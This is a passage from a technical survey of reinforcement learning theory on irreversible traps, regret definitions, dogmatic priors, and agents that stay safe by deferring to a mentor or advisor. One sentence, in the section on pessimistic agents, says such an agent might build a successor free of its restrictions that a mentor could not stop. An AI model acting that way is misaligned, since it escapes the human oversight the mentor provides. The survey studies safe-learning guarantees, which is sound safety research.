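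Whether an environment is recoverable also depends on the discounting. Suppose an environment normally gives a reward of 1 each round, and undoing a mistake takes ten rounds without reward. If the discount γ_k is 0.9^k, those ten rounds carry 65% of the remaining weight however late the mistake comes, so the environment isn't recoverable. If γ_k is e^(−√k)/√k, the agent looks further ahead as time passes, and the ten rounds carry 39% of the remaining weight at round 100, 5% at round 10,000 and 0.5% at round one million. Leike and colleagues note that whenever the effective horizon grows without limit, every weakly communicating environment with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the agent sees the state only partly.

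Their regret theorem needs three conditions on the weights, each of which rules out a particular failure:

| Condition | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every γ_k is positive | The agent doesn't care about rounds with zero weight and may lose any amount in them |
| The weights never increase | The agent may put its costly actions into rounds with low weight |
| H_t(ε)/t goes to zero for every ε | The agent may explore, again and again, for a fixed fraction of all the rounds so far |

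Given these conditions, recoverability turns asymptotic optimality in mean into sublinear regret:

1. Let π_m be the policy with the highest expected total reward over m rounds. By recoverability, the best value still attainable at a late round t is nearly the same whether the agent or π_m has been acting until then.
2. By asymptotic optimality, the agent's own value is close to the best attainable from its history. The value of π_m cannot exceed the best attainable from its own history.
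3. From some round t₀ onwards, therefore, the discounted future reward of π_m exceeds the agent's by less than ε.
4. A lemma converts this into ordinary, undiscounted reward. Over m rounds, π_m earns at most t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + H_m(ε)·(1 + ε)/(1 − ε) more than the agent.
5. Divided by m, the first and last terms go to zero and only ε remains. Since ε can be as small as one likes, regret per round goes to zero.

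Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment on the list. The theorem gives no rate, because t₀ depends on the unknown environment. If t₀ is a billion, the bound is not useful for the first billion rounds.

A trap breaks step 1 but not step 2, so a paper can prove asymptotic optimality even for environments full of traps. Leike and colleagues point out that even an agent that knows its environment can have linear regret there, because maximising discounted reward can mean accepting a permanent loss later for a gain now.

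### Why an asymptotically optimal agent can be in hell

Once the agent is in hell, every action is worth zero, so whatever it does is optimal and it meets the definition from its second round onwards. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore the traps as well, because any of them might hide a treasure.

They also give a class of bandits in which this thoroughness loses a lot of reward. There are n + 1 arms and n possible bandits. In bandit i, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 − ε, arm i + 1 gives 1, and the others give 0. Arm 1 is therefore nearly optimal in every bandit but never optimal. Thompson sampling always plays the best arm in the bandit it has sampled, so it never plays arm 1. It tries the other arms, ruling out one bandit with each failure, and loses about n/2 in reward before it finds the optimal arm. The Bayes-optimal policy,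 which maximises expected discounted reward under the prior, always plays arm 1 if ε is small enough, and loses εn over n rounds.

With n = 100 and ε = 0.01, Thompson sampling loses about 50 and the Bayes-optimal policy loses 1. The Bayes-optimal policy loses less because play stops after 100 rounds. Thompson sampling loses nothing more once it has found the best arm, while the Bayes-optimal policy keeps losing 0.01 a round, so their losses are equal after about 5,000 rounds. But if playing an arm that pays nothing also sent the agent to hell, an agent using Thompson sampling would have a 99% chance of ending up there in the first round, even though arm 1 safely pays 0.99 a round forever.

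### Trying everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that this danger is general. Their main theorem concerns an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. It assumes "No Heaven", meaning that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1, as it would if the agent could count on near-maximal rewards forever.

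Let E be any event, such as the agent's destruction. E is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring, and a fixed course of action lasting k rounds would, from that situation, bring about E with a probability above some fixed δ. The theorem states that, with probability 1, E either happens or stops being accessible. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the agent carries out the dangerous course of action only n − 1 times, although the situation keeps recurring.
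2. Imagine an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the nth attempt, and then pays the maximum reward forever. It is computable, so the agent has to be asymptotically optimal in it too.
3. The agent never makes the nth attempt, so it behaves the same way in both environments. In the imagined one, another attempt would be worth 1, while by the No Heaven assumption the agent's own value stays below that. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which is a contradiction.
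4. So the agent makes infinitely many attempts, each with a chance above δ of causing E. If δ is 1%, the chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 37%, and the chance of surviving 1,000 is at most 0.004%.

For courses of action longer than one round, they build up the argument one round at a time. A second theorem covers agents that are asymptotically optimal only on average over time, and it requires the dangerous situation to recur in a positive fraction of rounds. Leike and colleagues had left open whether Thompson sampling is one of these agents. Cohen and colleagues count it among them, but they also state that it tries everything in the required sense even without the No Heaven assumption. In Catt's experiments, asymptotically optimal agents often fell into traps.

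Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. They compare this with a mental hospital taking away patients' pens, and concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program. It may not suit an agent whose surroundings have become safer, either. The theorem puts no time limit on when the disaster happens. It also relies on the agent treating every computable environment as possible, including one in which the thousandth crash leads to very high reward. If the designer can rule out such environments beforehand, step 2 no longer works. The result is still stronger than the impossibility of sublinear regret, because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement.

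### A prior that forbids exploring

A Bayesian agent can weigh the danger of trying an action against what it might learn, and decide not to try it. The standard idealised example is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. It starts with a prior over all computable environments and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. Cohen and colleagues use a small example to show how such an agent stops exploring. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, but the agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the reward staying at 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start raises expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If a trial in round 100 fails, the probability that action 1 never gives a reward is 102/103. Another trial would then be worth at most 0.46, so the agent settles on action 0 permanently.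 This caution is reasonable, although the agent may be missing a higher reward.

With a bad prior, the caution need not be reasonable at all. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that for any computable policy π, however foolish, there is a prior under which AIXI follows π as long as π is expected to earn more than some small ε. They call it the dogmatic prior and construct it as follows:

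1. Start from any ordinary prior over all computable environments, and let ξ be the average environment it predicts.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves like ξ for as long as the agent follows π, and pays zero forever after the first deviation.
3. Give ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε).

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict exactly the same observations, so what it observes cannot change the weights it gives them. Deviating earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.05, the agent is 95% sure that deviating leads to hell and values it at no more than 0.048, so it keeps following π if it expects π to earn 0.06.

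*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that, in simpler problems, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any bandit arm with a positive mean reward, or make it predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing. These failures can occur even though the prior gives positive weight to every computable environment. Researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites the dogmatic prior as a notable reason why it does not.

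If the agent considers only MDPs in which it can always recover from any state, and its effective horizon grows without limit, the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for any prior. With a bounded horizon, a dogmatic prior can still keep the agent on a suboptimal policy forever.

### Whether there is a trap depends on the hypotheses

Adding exploration steps to a Bayesian agent would cure dogmatism, since the agent would sometimes try other actions regardless of its beliefs. Alex Appel argues against this in the essay *Musings on Exploration*, because catastrophe is guaranteed if an environment contains irreversible traps and the agent never stops exploring. Appel's examples of actions not worth exploring include launching a nuclear arsenal and flying downwards near the ground.

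The argument still holds if the agent explores less often over time. Suppose one action in ten is fatal, and the agent picks an action at random with probability 1/t in round t, roughly the schedule that gives logarithmic regret in bandits. It has about a 24% chance of surviving a million rounds and about a 6% chance of surviving a trillion. If the probability is 1/t² instead, the agent has an 84% chance of surviving forever, but it makes fewer than two random trials in total on average, which is too few to learn from.

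Appel proposes that the agent explore only when it believes that an action is not a trap and that the information is worth any loss from exploring. Appel expects evidence about most suspected traps to be available elsewhere. For example, small nuclear tests show what a full arsenal would do.

Vanessa Kosoy replied in a comment on the essay that this isn't quite true, and that whether an environment contains a trap depends on how one divides one's uncertainty into hypotheses. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell with probability 30%, while B leads to each with probability 50%. If this is a single environment with random outcomes, the best policy takes A, so an agent that takes A has zero regret even when it lands in hell.

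The same uncertainty can be modeled as several deterministic environments, each with fixed outcomes for A and B. If the two outcomes are independent, the probability that A leads to hell and B to heaven is 30% × 50%, or 15%. In that environment, an agent that takes A has a regret of T. Averaged over the environments, its regret is 0.15T, and its worst-case regret is T. The agent's action and expected reward are the same as before, but the comparison policy is now chosen with the outcomes of A and B known.

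Kosoy concludes that designers cannot realistically promise an agent that will deal with every trap, but they can aim for one that is optimal relative to their beliefs. This seems right, and it explains why linear regret need not mean that the agent chose badly. But the guarantee then depends on the prior, and even a dogmatic agent is optimal relative to its own beliefs. Kosoy adds that the Bayes-optimal policy is harder to compute than Thompson sampling.

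### Regret that starts afresh in each episode

Many regret bounds for reinforcement learning are episodic, meaning they divide the run into stretches of, say, ten rounds. In one of the two versions Kosoy distinguishes, the environment returns to its starting state after each episode, so a fatal action ruins at most one episode and the agent can learn from it. This is true of a simulator or a board game, but not of surgery or a spacecraft.

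In the other version, the environment never resets, but the comparison restarts each episode from the agent's current state. The regret for an episode is what the best policy would have earned from that state, minus what the agent earned. Suppose the agent goes to hell in its first round and play lasts 100 episodes of ten rounds. Compared with a policy that went to heaven, its regret is 1,000. Its episodic regret is only 10, all from the first episode, because even the best policy earns nothing once it starts in hell. That total stays at 10 however long play continues, so the regret is sublinear.

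*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes this as defining regret relative to prior errors, and puts asymptotic optimality in the same category. Kosoy warns that algorithms with sublinear regret in this sense, over a wide enough class of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter. Readers should therefore check where a bound's comparison policy starts, because the bound gives no protection against traps if that policy starts from the agent's current state. Plaut and colleagues, like Kosoy, keep the stricter comparison and let the agent consult an advisor ("Getting guarantees by asking for help or acting cautiously").

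### When a run of losses ends play

An environment can also be unforgiving even if no single action is fatal. In *The Survival Bandit Problem*, Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022) study a bandit with rewards between −1 and 1 and a starting budget B. Each reward adds to the budget or reduces it, and play stops for good when the budget reaches zero. An investor can run out of money this way, and an ethics committee may halt a drug trial after too many bad outcomes.

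If B is larger than the number of rounds, ruin is impossible and the problem is an ordinary bandit. If B is small, ruin cuts off almost all the reward. The expected total reward is then roughly the probability of survival times what the policy would earn without the budget limit. Any avoidable risk of ruin that doesn't shrink as T grows therefore adds linear regret.

The action with the highest mean reward may not be the best one for survival. Suppose the starting budget B is 5. Action C wins 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 1 otherwise, so its mean is 0.2. Action D wins 1 with probability 0.1, loses 1 with probability 0.01, and otherwise leaves the budget unchanged, so its mean is 0.09. For rewards like these, the probability of eventual ruin is the chance of a loss divided by the chance of a win, raised to the power B. That probability is 13% for C and 0.001% for D. Over 10,000 rounds,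 always playing C earns about 1,740 on average, and always playing D earns about 900. Playing D until the budget reaches 30 and then switching to C earns about 1,970.

That plan requires knowing both actions in advance. An agent that doesn't know them must learn at the start, when its budget is smallest. Suppose B is 1, every play wins or loses 1, and one of two unfamiliar actions wins 90% of the time and the other 60%. Because the agent can't tell which is which, there is at least one arrangement of the two in which it starts with the worse action at least half the time. Always playing the better action survives with probability 89%. In that arrangement, the agent survives with probability at most 74%, even if it plays perfectly from the second round on, and it loses about 0.12T compared with always playing the better action. The argument is the same as for heaven and hell, but with probabilities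 of ruin instead of certainties.

Riou and colleagues prove the general result that, for any policy, there are reward distributions for which another policy earns more by an amount proportional to T. They therefore aim for Pareto optimality, meaning that no other policy does at least as well for all reward distributions and better for some. They construct a policy that achieves this for rewards of −1, 0 or 1, but Pareto optimality does not limit how much the agent loses in a particular environment. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) instead builds aversion to ruin into the objective, with a parameter that sets its weight relative to reward.

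If one of the K actions never loses and B is greater than K − 1, an agent that always takes the action with the highest average so far has no risk of ruin, even if it doesn't know beforehand which action is safe.

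## Getting guarantees by asking for help or acting cautiously

An agent cannot safely find a trap by entering it, so it needs another source of information. The designer can build this knowledge in, for example as a list of forbidden actions or a safe policy. Kosoy points out that people already have this knowledge for any task they can do themselves, but much of it is hard to write down because it is complex and partly intuitive. Alternatively, the agent can ask someone who has it. With a suitable advisor, sublinear regret is possible even where traps exist. The published guarantees differ mainly in what they require of the advisor and how often the agent has to ask.

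### Delegating a decision

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, in each round the agent either acts itself or delegates the decision to an advisor. The advisor's action takes effect as if it were the agent's own, and the agent sees the action and the resulting state. The agent solves the heaven-and-hell example in one round, without losing anything, by delegating to the advisor, who chooses the action that leads to heaven.

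The advisor must meet two conditions in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that lowers the value attainable in the long run, and so never enters a trap.
- With a probability above some fixed ε, the advisor takes an action that is optimal for long-term planning.

The second condition is weak. In an ordinary bandit with K actions, no action is a trap, so an advisor who picks at random qualifies if ε is below 1/K. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would have linear regret, so the agent has to become better than its advisor.

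The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses. Each describes a finite MDP and how the advisor behaves in it, and in each one the advisor meets both conditions. The algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling:

1. Draw a hypothesis according to the current probabilities, and keep it for an interval of ℓ rounds.
2. In each round, look up the best action under the drawn hypothesis.
3. Test whether that action is safe. If every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking it in this state, take it. Otherwise, delegate.
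4. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's action.
5. Discard every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If the drawn hypothesis is one of them, spend the rest of the interval taking actions that pass the test in step 3, and delegate when there are none.

The test works because the advisor never enters a trap, so any action the advisor might take is safe, even if the agent has never seen the advisor take it.

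The agent discounts rewards by a constant factor γ, so 1/(1 − γ) acts as the number of rounds. Regret is of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4) and, with high probability, the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, if γ is 0.9999, the agent loses 1,000 of a possible 10,000 units of reward (10%) and delegates 10 times. If 1/(1 − γ) is 100 million, it loses 1% of the possible reward and delegates 100 times.

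The constants matter a lot, though. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and two actions, ε is 0.1, and a nonfatal mistake loses about one round's reward. Even if the theorem's unspecified constant is only 1, the regret bound exceeds the total possible reward until 1/(1 − γ) reaches about 55 million.

### What each assumption buys

Kosoy proves that the share of the total reward lost is at most a constant times the sum of four terms. In the table, t is the reward lost from a mistake that isn't fatal.

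| Term | Source of the loss | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| ηN | The agent may discard the true hypothesis | A low threshold η |
| t/ℓ | An interval may end in a poor state | Nobody takes an unsafe action, so the damage is at most about t |
| √((1 − γ)ℓ ln N/η) | The agent acts on wrong hypotheses until it can tell them apart | The list of hypotheses is finite |
| (1 − γ)ℓ ln N·(1/ε + K)/η² | The agent delegates, and the advisor may act poorly | The advisor takes a best action with probability above ε |

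The last term comes from bounding how much the agent can learn by delegating. The agent delegates only when the remaining hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so watching the advisor helps tell them apart. Each delegation yields information of order at least ηε on average. The initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε). If ε were zero, the advisor might never take the best action, and the agent might never learn that the action is safe.

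Discarding hypotheses lets the agent take small risks. If the agent never discarded any, one far-fetched hypothesis under which the advisor would never take some action could make the agent delegate every time it wanted to take that action. The drawback is that the agent may discard the true hypothesis, with probability at most η(N − 1).

Setting η = (1 − γ)^(1/4) and ℓ = (1 − γ)^(−1/4) makes all four terms of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and multiplying by 1/(1 − γ) gives the regret bound. Both settings depend on γ, so the designer has to choose the planning horizon in advance.

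The agent relies on the advisor never taking an unsafe action. Suppose the advisor once takes an action that has a 1% chance of leading to a trap, and nothing bad happens. The agent then assigns probability zero to every hypothesis under which that action is unsafe, including the true one, because under those hypotheses the advisor would never take it. If the action seems to give high reward, the agent may repeat it, and after 100 repetitions its chance of having avoided the trap is 37%.

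### Letting a mentor do the exploring

A finite list of MDPs is a strong assumption. Cohen and colleagues, who proved that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated, avoid this assumption with an agent called Mentee, which considers every computable environment. Mentee aims only to do as well as a mentor, and it never explores on its own. In each round it either lets the mentor choose the action or takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under its current beliefs.

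The probability of deferring to the mentor depends on how much Mentee expects to learn. Its expected information gain is the amount by which it expects its beliefs to change, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its later and present beliefs. In a simple bandit, the expected gain from one more play of an action falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of plays so far. In general, the probability of deferring is

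Σ_m Σ_k 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{1, (c/m)·V_{m,k}}

where m runs over all positive whole numbers, k runs from 0 to m − 1, and c is a constant. V_{m,k} is the information that Mentee expected, k rounds ago, to gain by following the mentor for m rounds. The formula covers every length m because a mentor may reveal something useful only after many steps. It includes earlier estimates so that Mentee has a reasonable chance of following the mentor to the end of a promising stretch.

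Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can only gain a finite amount of information. The probability that it defers to the mentor therefore goes to zero. By then, Mentee correctly predicts how much reward it would get by following the mentor, and it would change its behaviour if it were getting less. In the limit, Mentee's value is at least the mentor's, provided that Mentee's effective horizon is bounded.

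Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers, and traps that give −30 in every round forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor. It also earned more than Thompson sampling and two other asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. The test favoured Mentee because a mentor that moves at random is easy to beat, and because this mentor suited Mentee's prior, under which a mentor picks at random from some subset of the four directions in each cell.

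Mentee explores safely, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it can still enter a trap when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs.

### Avoiding what has never happened

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, deal with the steps on which the agent acts for itself. Their agent ranks environments by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover a share β of its beliefs. It then picks the policy whose worst expected reward across those environments is highest. ("Planning for the worst case over a set of environments" discusses such rules in general.)

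To decide whether to defer, the agent samples an environment and a mentor policy from its beliefs. It defers if that mentor would earn more in that environment than the agent's worst-case estimate of its own earnings plus a random margin, or if the worst-case estimate is zero. Like Mentee, the agent does at least as well as the mentor in the limit and asks for help less and less often.

It also avoids dangers that nobody has described to it. Let E be any event that the agent's models are powerful enough to detect. Cohen and Hutter prove that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause E:

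1. Imagine an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until E happens, and then pays zero forever.
2. Until E happens, both environments predict the same observations, so evidence cannot change their relative probability.
3. If β is high enough, the imagined environment is therefore always among those the agent considers.
4. Any policy that would cause E immediately has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses a different policy, or defers if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

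The dogmatic prior kept an agent on a foolish policy in much the same way, by assigning zero reward to any deviation. Here the zero reward applies to unprecedented events, so a mentor can remove it by setting a precedent.

The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. The probability that it fails is at most (1 − β)/(c_E·w), where w is the prior probability of the true environment and c_E is the imagined environment's prior probability divided by w. If w is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, β must be 0.9999999 to lower this bound to 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a long period in which the mentor chooses every action, which could make the true environment much more probable before the agent takes over.

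The agent can still improve on the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. Suppose the mentor picks between two actions with equal probability, and one gives a reward of 1 while the other gives 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it takes the better action more than half the time in the long run.

A successor, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), replaces the worst-case calculation with a wider range of possible rewards. It describes a Bayesian agent whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 but whose prior allows rewards as low as −L. If the agent assigns probability p to an action leading to −L forever, the action's value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L at 999, a probability of 0.2% lowers this bound to −1. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the best value it can expect is −1 or less. It also explores by following a randomly chosen mentor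 for a while, and it starts one of these periods with probability t^(−1/3) in round t.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent never causes E before a mentor does if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E and C is a constant. Each additional bit in K(E) doubles the required L, and a larger L allows more safety handovers. Their expected number is at most L·ln(1/w)/(1 − γ), which is about 7 million if L is 1,000, γ is 0.99 and w is 2^(−100).

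Unlike the 2020 paper, theirs gives a rate for performance, showing that the number of rounds in which the agent's value is noticeably below the best mentor's grows hardly faster than T^(2/3). But like the results for Mentee and the 2020 agent, this bound compares the agent with what the mentor would earn starting from the history the agent has reached, so it doesn't rule out traps. Any protection against them has to come from the separate theorem about unprecedented events, which Mentee lacks.

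Neither pessimistic agent is practical. The 2020 agent is intractable except with very simple sets of models, and the 2026 agent is not computable. Ebtekar and Cohen note that their agent cannot distinguish good novelty from bad, so it cannot reach an outcome that takes more skill than any mentor has. It might also build a successor that lacks its restrictions and that a mentor taking over later might be unable to stop.

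### Why total regret has to go to zero

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines the payoff in each round as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these payoffs, and its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own.

Sublinear growth is then not enough. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent plays 10,000 rounds:

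| Risk per round | Sum of the risks | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

The sum in the first row is the square root of T, the number of rounds. That would be a good regret bound for an ordinary bandit, but here it means catastrophe is almost certain. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require the total regret to go to zero as T grows. Regret still accumulates within a run, but an agent that knows it will play for longer has to be more careful from the start.

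This is provably impossible in general for an agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, with no pattern across sections. An agent that asks 100 times in a million rounds has advice about at most 1% of the sections and has to guess in the others. It guesses wrong about 495,000 times, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of survival is about 4 in a million, while the mentor is certain to survive. As the number of rounds T grows, the number of sections can grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than T, in which case the agent's regret approaches 1.

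### Carrying advice over to similar situations

Plaut and colleagues get a positive result from two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity, as measured by the Littlestone dimension or, if situations are drawn from distributions that aren't too concentrated, the VC dimension. This rules out mentors whose answers vary without pattern across a growing number of sections.

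The other assumption, local generalisation, is that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Each situation is described by n numbers. Using the mentor's action for situation x′ in situation x changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is now a fixed constant unrelated to the previous agent's penalty. The example with 10,000 sections satisfies local generalisation, so this assumption is not enough by itself.

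Their agent combines a standard learning algorithm with a test for unfamiliar situations:

1. Give every policy in the class (or in a finite approximation of it) a weight.
2. In some rounds, chosen at random, ask the mentor and lower the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer.
3. In other rounds, draw a policy according to the weights and see which action it recommends.
4. If the mentor has recommended the same action in a sufficiently similar situation, take it. Otherwise, ask.

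The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the similarity test limits the harm from each one. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues generalise the method and reduce the number of questions from order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) to order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithms. If n and L are both 1 and T is a million, the agent asks about 32,000 times and makes about 32 mistakes, leaving out constants and logarithms. Each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk, for a total of at most about 3%.

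The rates get much worse as n grows. Over a million rounds, the agent asks for help in about 3% of rounds if n is 1, 18% if n is 3, and 53% if n is 10. Reducing this to 3% when n is 10 would take around 10^33 rounds. Examples collected in advance might help, because the agent would not have to cover the whole space with questions.

The method also assumes that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. Suppose the risk of cancer rose sharply once a spot on an X-ray exceeded 3 millimetres. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres are almost the same size, but advice about one could be dangerous for the other, so the distance measure would have to treat them as very different. If advice doesn't transfer at all, so that any departure from the mentor's action is fatal, the agent has to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general, even for policy classes of finite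 VC dimension.

### From survival to reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may earn little reward. Plaut and colleagues extend the guarantee to cover reward in MDPs with infinitely many states and irreversible actions. They measure regret against a mentor who starts from the same state and acts separately, so regret includes the full effect of any lasting harm the agent causes.

The algorithm stays the same. Let R be a bound on its total regret in the catastrophe problem, with payoffs added up instead of multiplied. The proof splits the loss of reward into two parts:

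- The agent may be in worse states than the mentor would be. Treating suitable transition probabilities as payoffs shows that the chance of being in any given set of states differs by at most R. Rewards are at most 1, so this loses at most R per round, or TR altogether.
- The agent may take worse actions than the mentor would in the same states. If advice about rewards also transfers between similar states, this adds at most R.

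The bound is therefore (T + 1)R. Ignoring logarithms, R is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), so the bound is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). This is sublinear only because R goes to zero as T grows, and it is close to linear when n is large.

The agent only matches its mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible reward even if its advisor rarely acts optimally. However, Kosoy's result requires a finite number of states and hypotheses.

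### When the advisor is wrong

Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, so an agent with low regret can still be as dangerous as the mentor. A mentor with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round has a 0.005% chance of avoiding catastrophe for a million rounds, so a guarantee of doing almost as well is worthless. They suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which no almost perfectly safe mentor exists.

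Even a careful mentor may be unable to recognise danger. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may avoid a disastrous sequence of actions only because it is too complicated to stumble on, and that they might not object if the agent proposed it. This is a reason to have mentors demonstrate actions instead of relying on them to veto bad ones.

A mentor who takes over also has to deal with the situation the agent has created. A driver who would never enter a bend too fast may not know what to do if they take the wheel halfway through one, with the car already going too fast. Ebtekar and Cohen raise this problem for their own theorem, which protects against E only if the mentors never cause it.

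Some protection can remain even if a mentor causes E. When L is 1,000 times the minimum for E, the bound implies that E must happen at least 36 times before the agent can cause it by its own choice. This delay helps if E is a minor accident, but not if the first occurrence is fatal.

### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent decline to act. An agent that acts in the first round regardless of the situation can have infinite expected regret, because losses have no upper limit. For example, if for every k a situation with probability 1/2^k causes a loss of 2^k, each k adds 1 to the expected loss.

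Too much caution also fails. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out when acting is beneficial, and sublinear regret is impossible. Plaut's algorithm learns only in situations where it can guarantee that an error will not be catastrophic. Its expected regret is sublinear when situations are drawn independently from one distribution, though the bound again depends exponentially on the number of dimensions.

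## Checking whether rewards depend on past actions

A trap is the extreme case of an environment whose rewards depend on the agent's past actions. Milder cases are common. De Farias and Megiddo, in *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, contrast a driver, whose choice of route hardly affects traffic, with an airline, whose prices affect what its rivals charge next. The airline can reverse a price cut, so it may not face a trap. But a standard regret bound can still mislead it, because the usual regret calculation assumes that rivals would have charged the same prices whatever the airline did.

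### What ordinary regret holds fixed

Let u_t(a₁, …, a_t) be the reward in round t, which may now depend on all the agent's actions so far. Most theorems about adversarial bandits use the following regret, also known as external regret:

max_a E[Σ_t u_t(a₁, …, a_{t−1}, a)] − E[Σ_t u_t(a₁, …, a_t)]

The comparison action a replaces only the current action in each round. The agent's earlier actions and the environment's responses to them stay the same. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that this describes an impossible situation, in which the environment reacts to the agent's real actions while the agent plays a instead.

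The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much this matters. In each round, the agent and its opponent choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the agent's previous action.

An agent that always cooperates earns 3 a round. The opponent's recorded moves are all cooperation, and defecting against them would have earned 5 a round, so the agent's ordinary regret is 2 a round. An agent that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. Cooperating against the opponent's recorded moves in that game would have earned 3 in the first round and 0 after that, so this agent has no ordinary regret, although it earns about a third as much as the agent that always cooperates.

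Learning doesn't help an agent that aims for low ordinary regret. Compared with always defecting, each round of cooperation adds 2 to that regret if the opponent cooperated and 1 if the opponent defected. Sublinear regret therefore requires defecting in almost every round, which earns about 1 per round against tit-for-tat. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) notes that when both players learn this way, their play converges to mutual defection.

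### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari propose measuring policy regret instead:

max_a Σ_t u_t(a, …, a) − E[Σ_t u_t(a₁, …, a_t)]

Now the comparison action replaces the whole history, so the environment responds to it. Over 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns 300 and always defecting earns 104. The cooperator's policy regret is therefore 0 and the defector's is 196. These values still depend on the choice of comparison, since cooperating for 99 rounds and then defecting would earn 302.

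Sometimes an agent cannot keep both policy regret and ordinary regret low. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz et al., 2018) gives an example in which rewards depend on the agent's last two actions. If those two were the same, repeating the action gives a reward of 1/2 and switching gives 1. If they differed, every action gives 0. Repeating one action for 1,000 rounds earns about 500. Its policy regret is zero, but its ordinary regret is about 500, because a different action would have earned 1 in nearly every round with the past actions held fixed. Alternating between two actions earns almost nothing and has almost no ordinary regret. In this environment, any sequence of actions with sublinear regret of one kind has linear regret of the other.

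They also prove that the conflict disappears when both players use low-regret algorithms that are stable, meaning that changing the other player's last m actions has very little total effect on an algorithm's choices. Many standard algorithms are stable, but tit-for-tat is not, because it reverses its move after a single defection. Their comparison replaces only the agent's last m actions, so it leaves out responses that take longer than that to appear.

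The wording of a theorem may not reveal which regret it bounds. EXP3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, has a regret bound of order √T against "adaptive" adversaries. This bound is on ordinary regret, so Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013) warn in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* that readers can easily misunderstand such results.

### Environments that never forget

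No algorithm has sublinear policy regret against every environment that responds to past actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with essentially the heaven-and-hell example, where the first action determines all later rewards. Policy regret is linear in this example, but ordinary regret is zero because all actions give the same reward after the first round.

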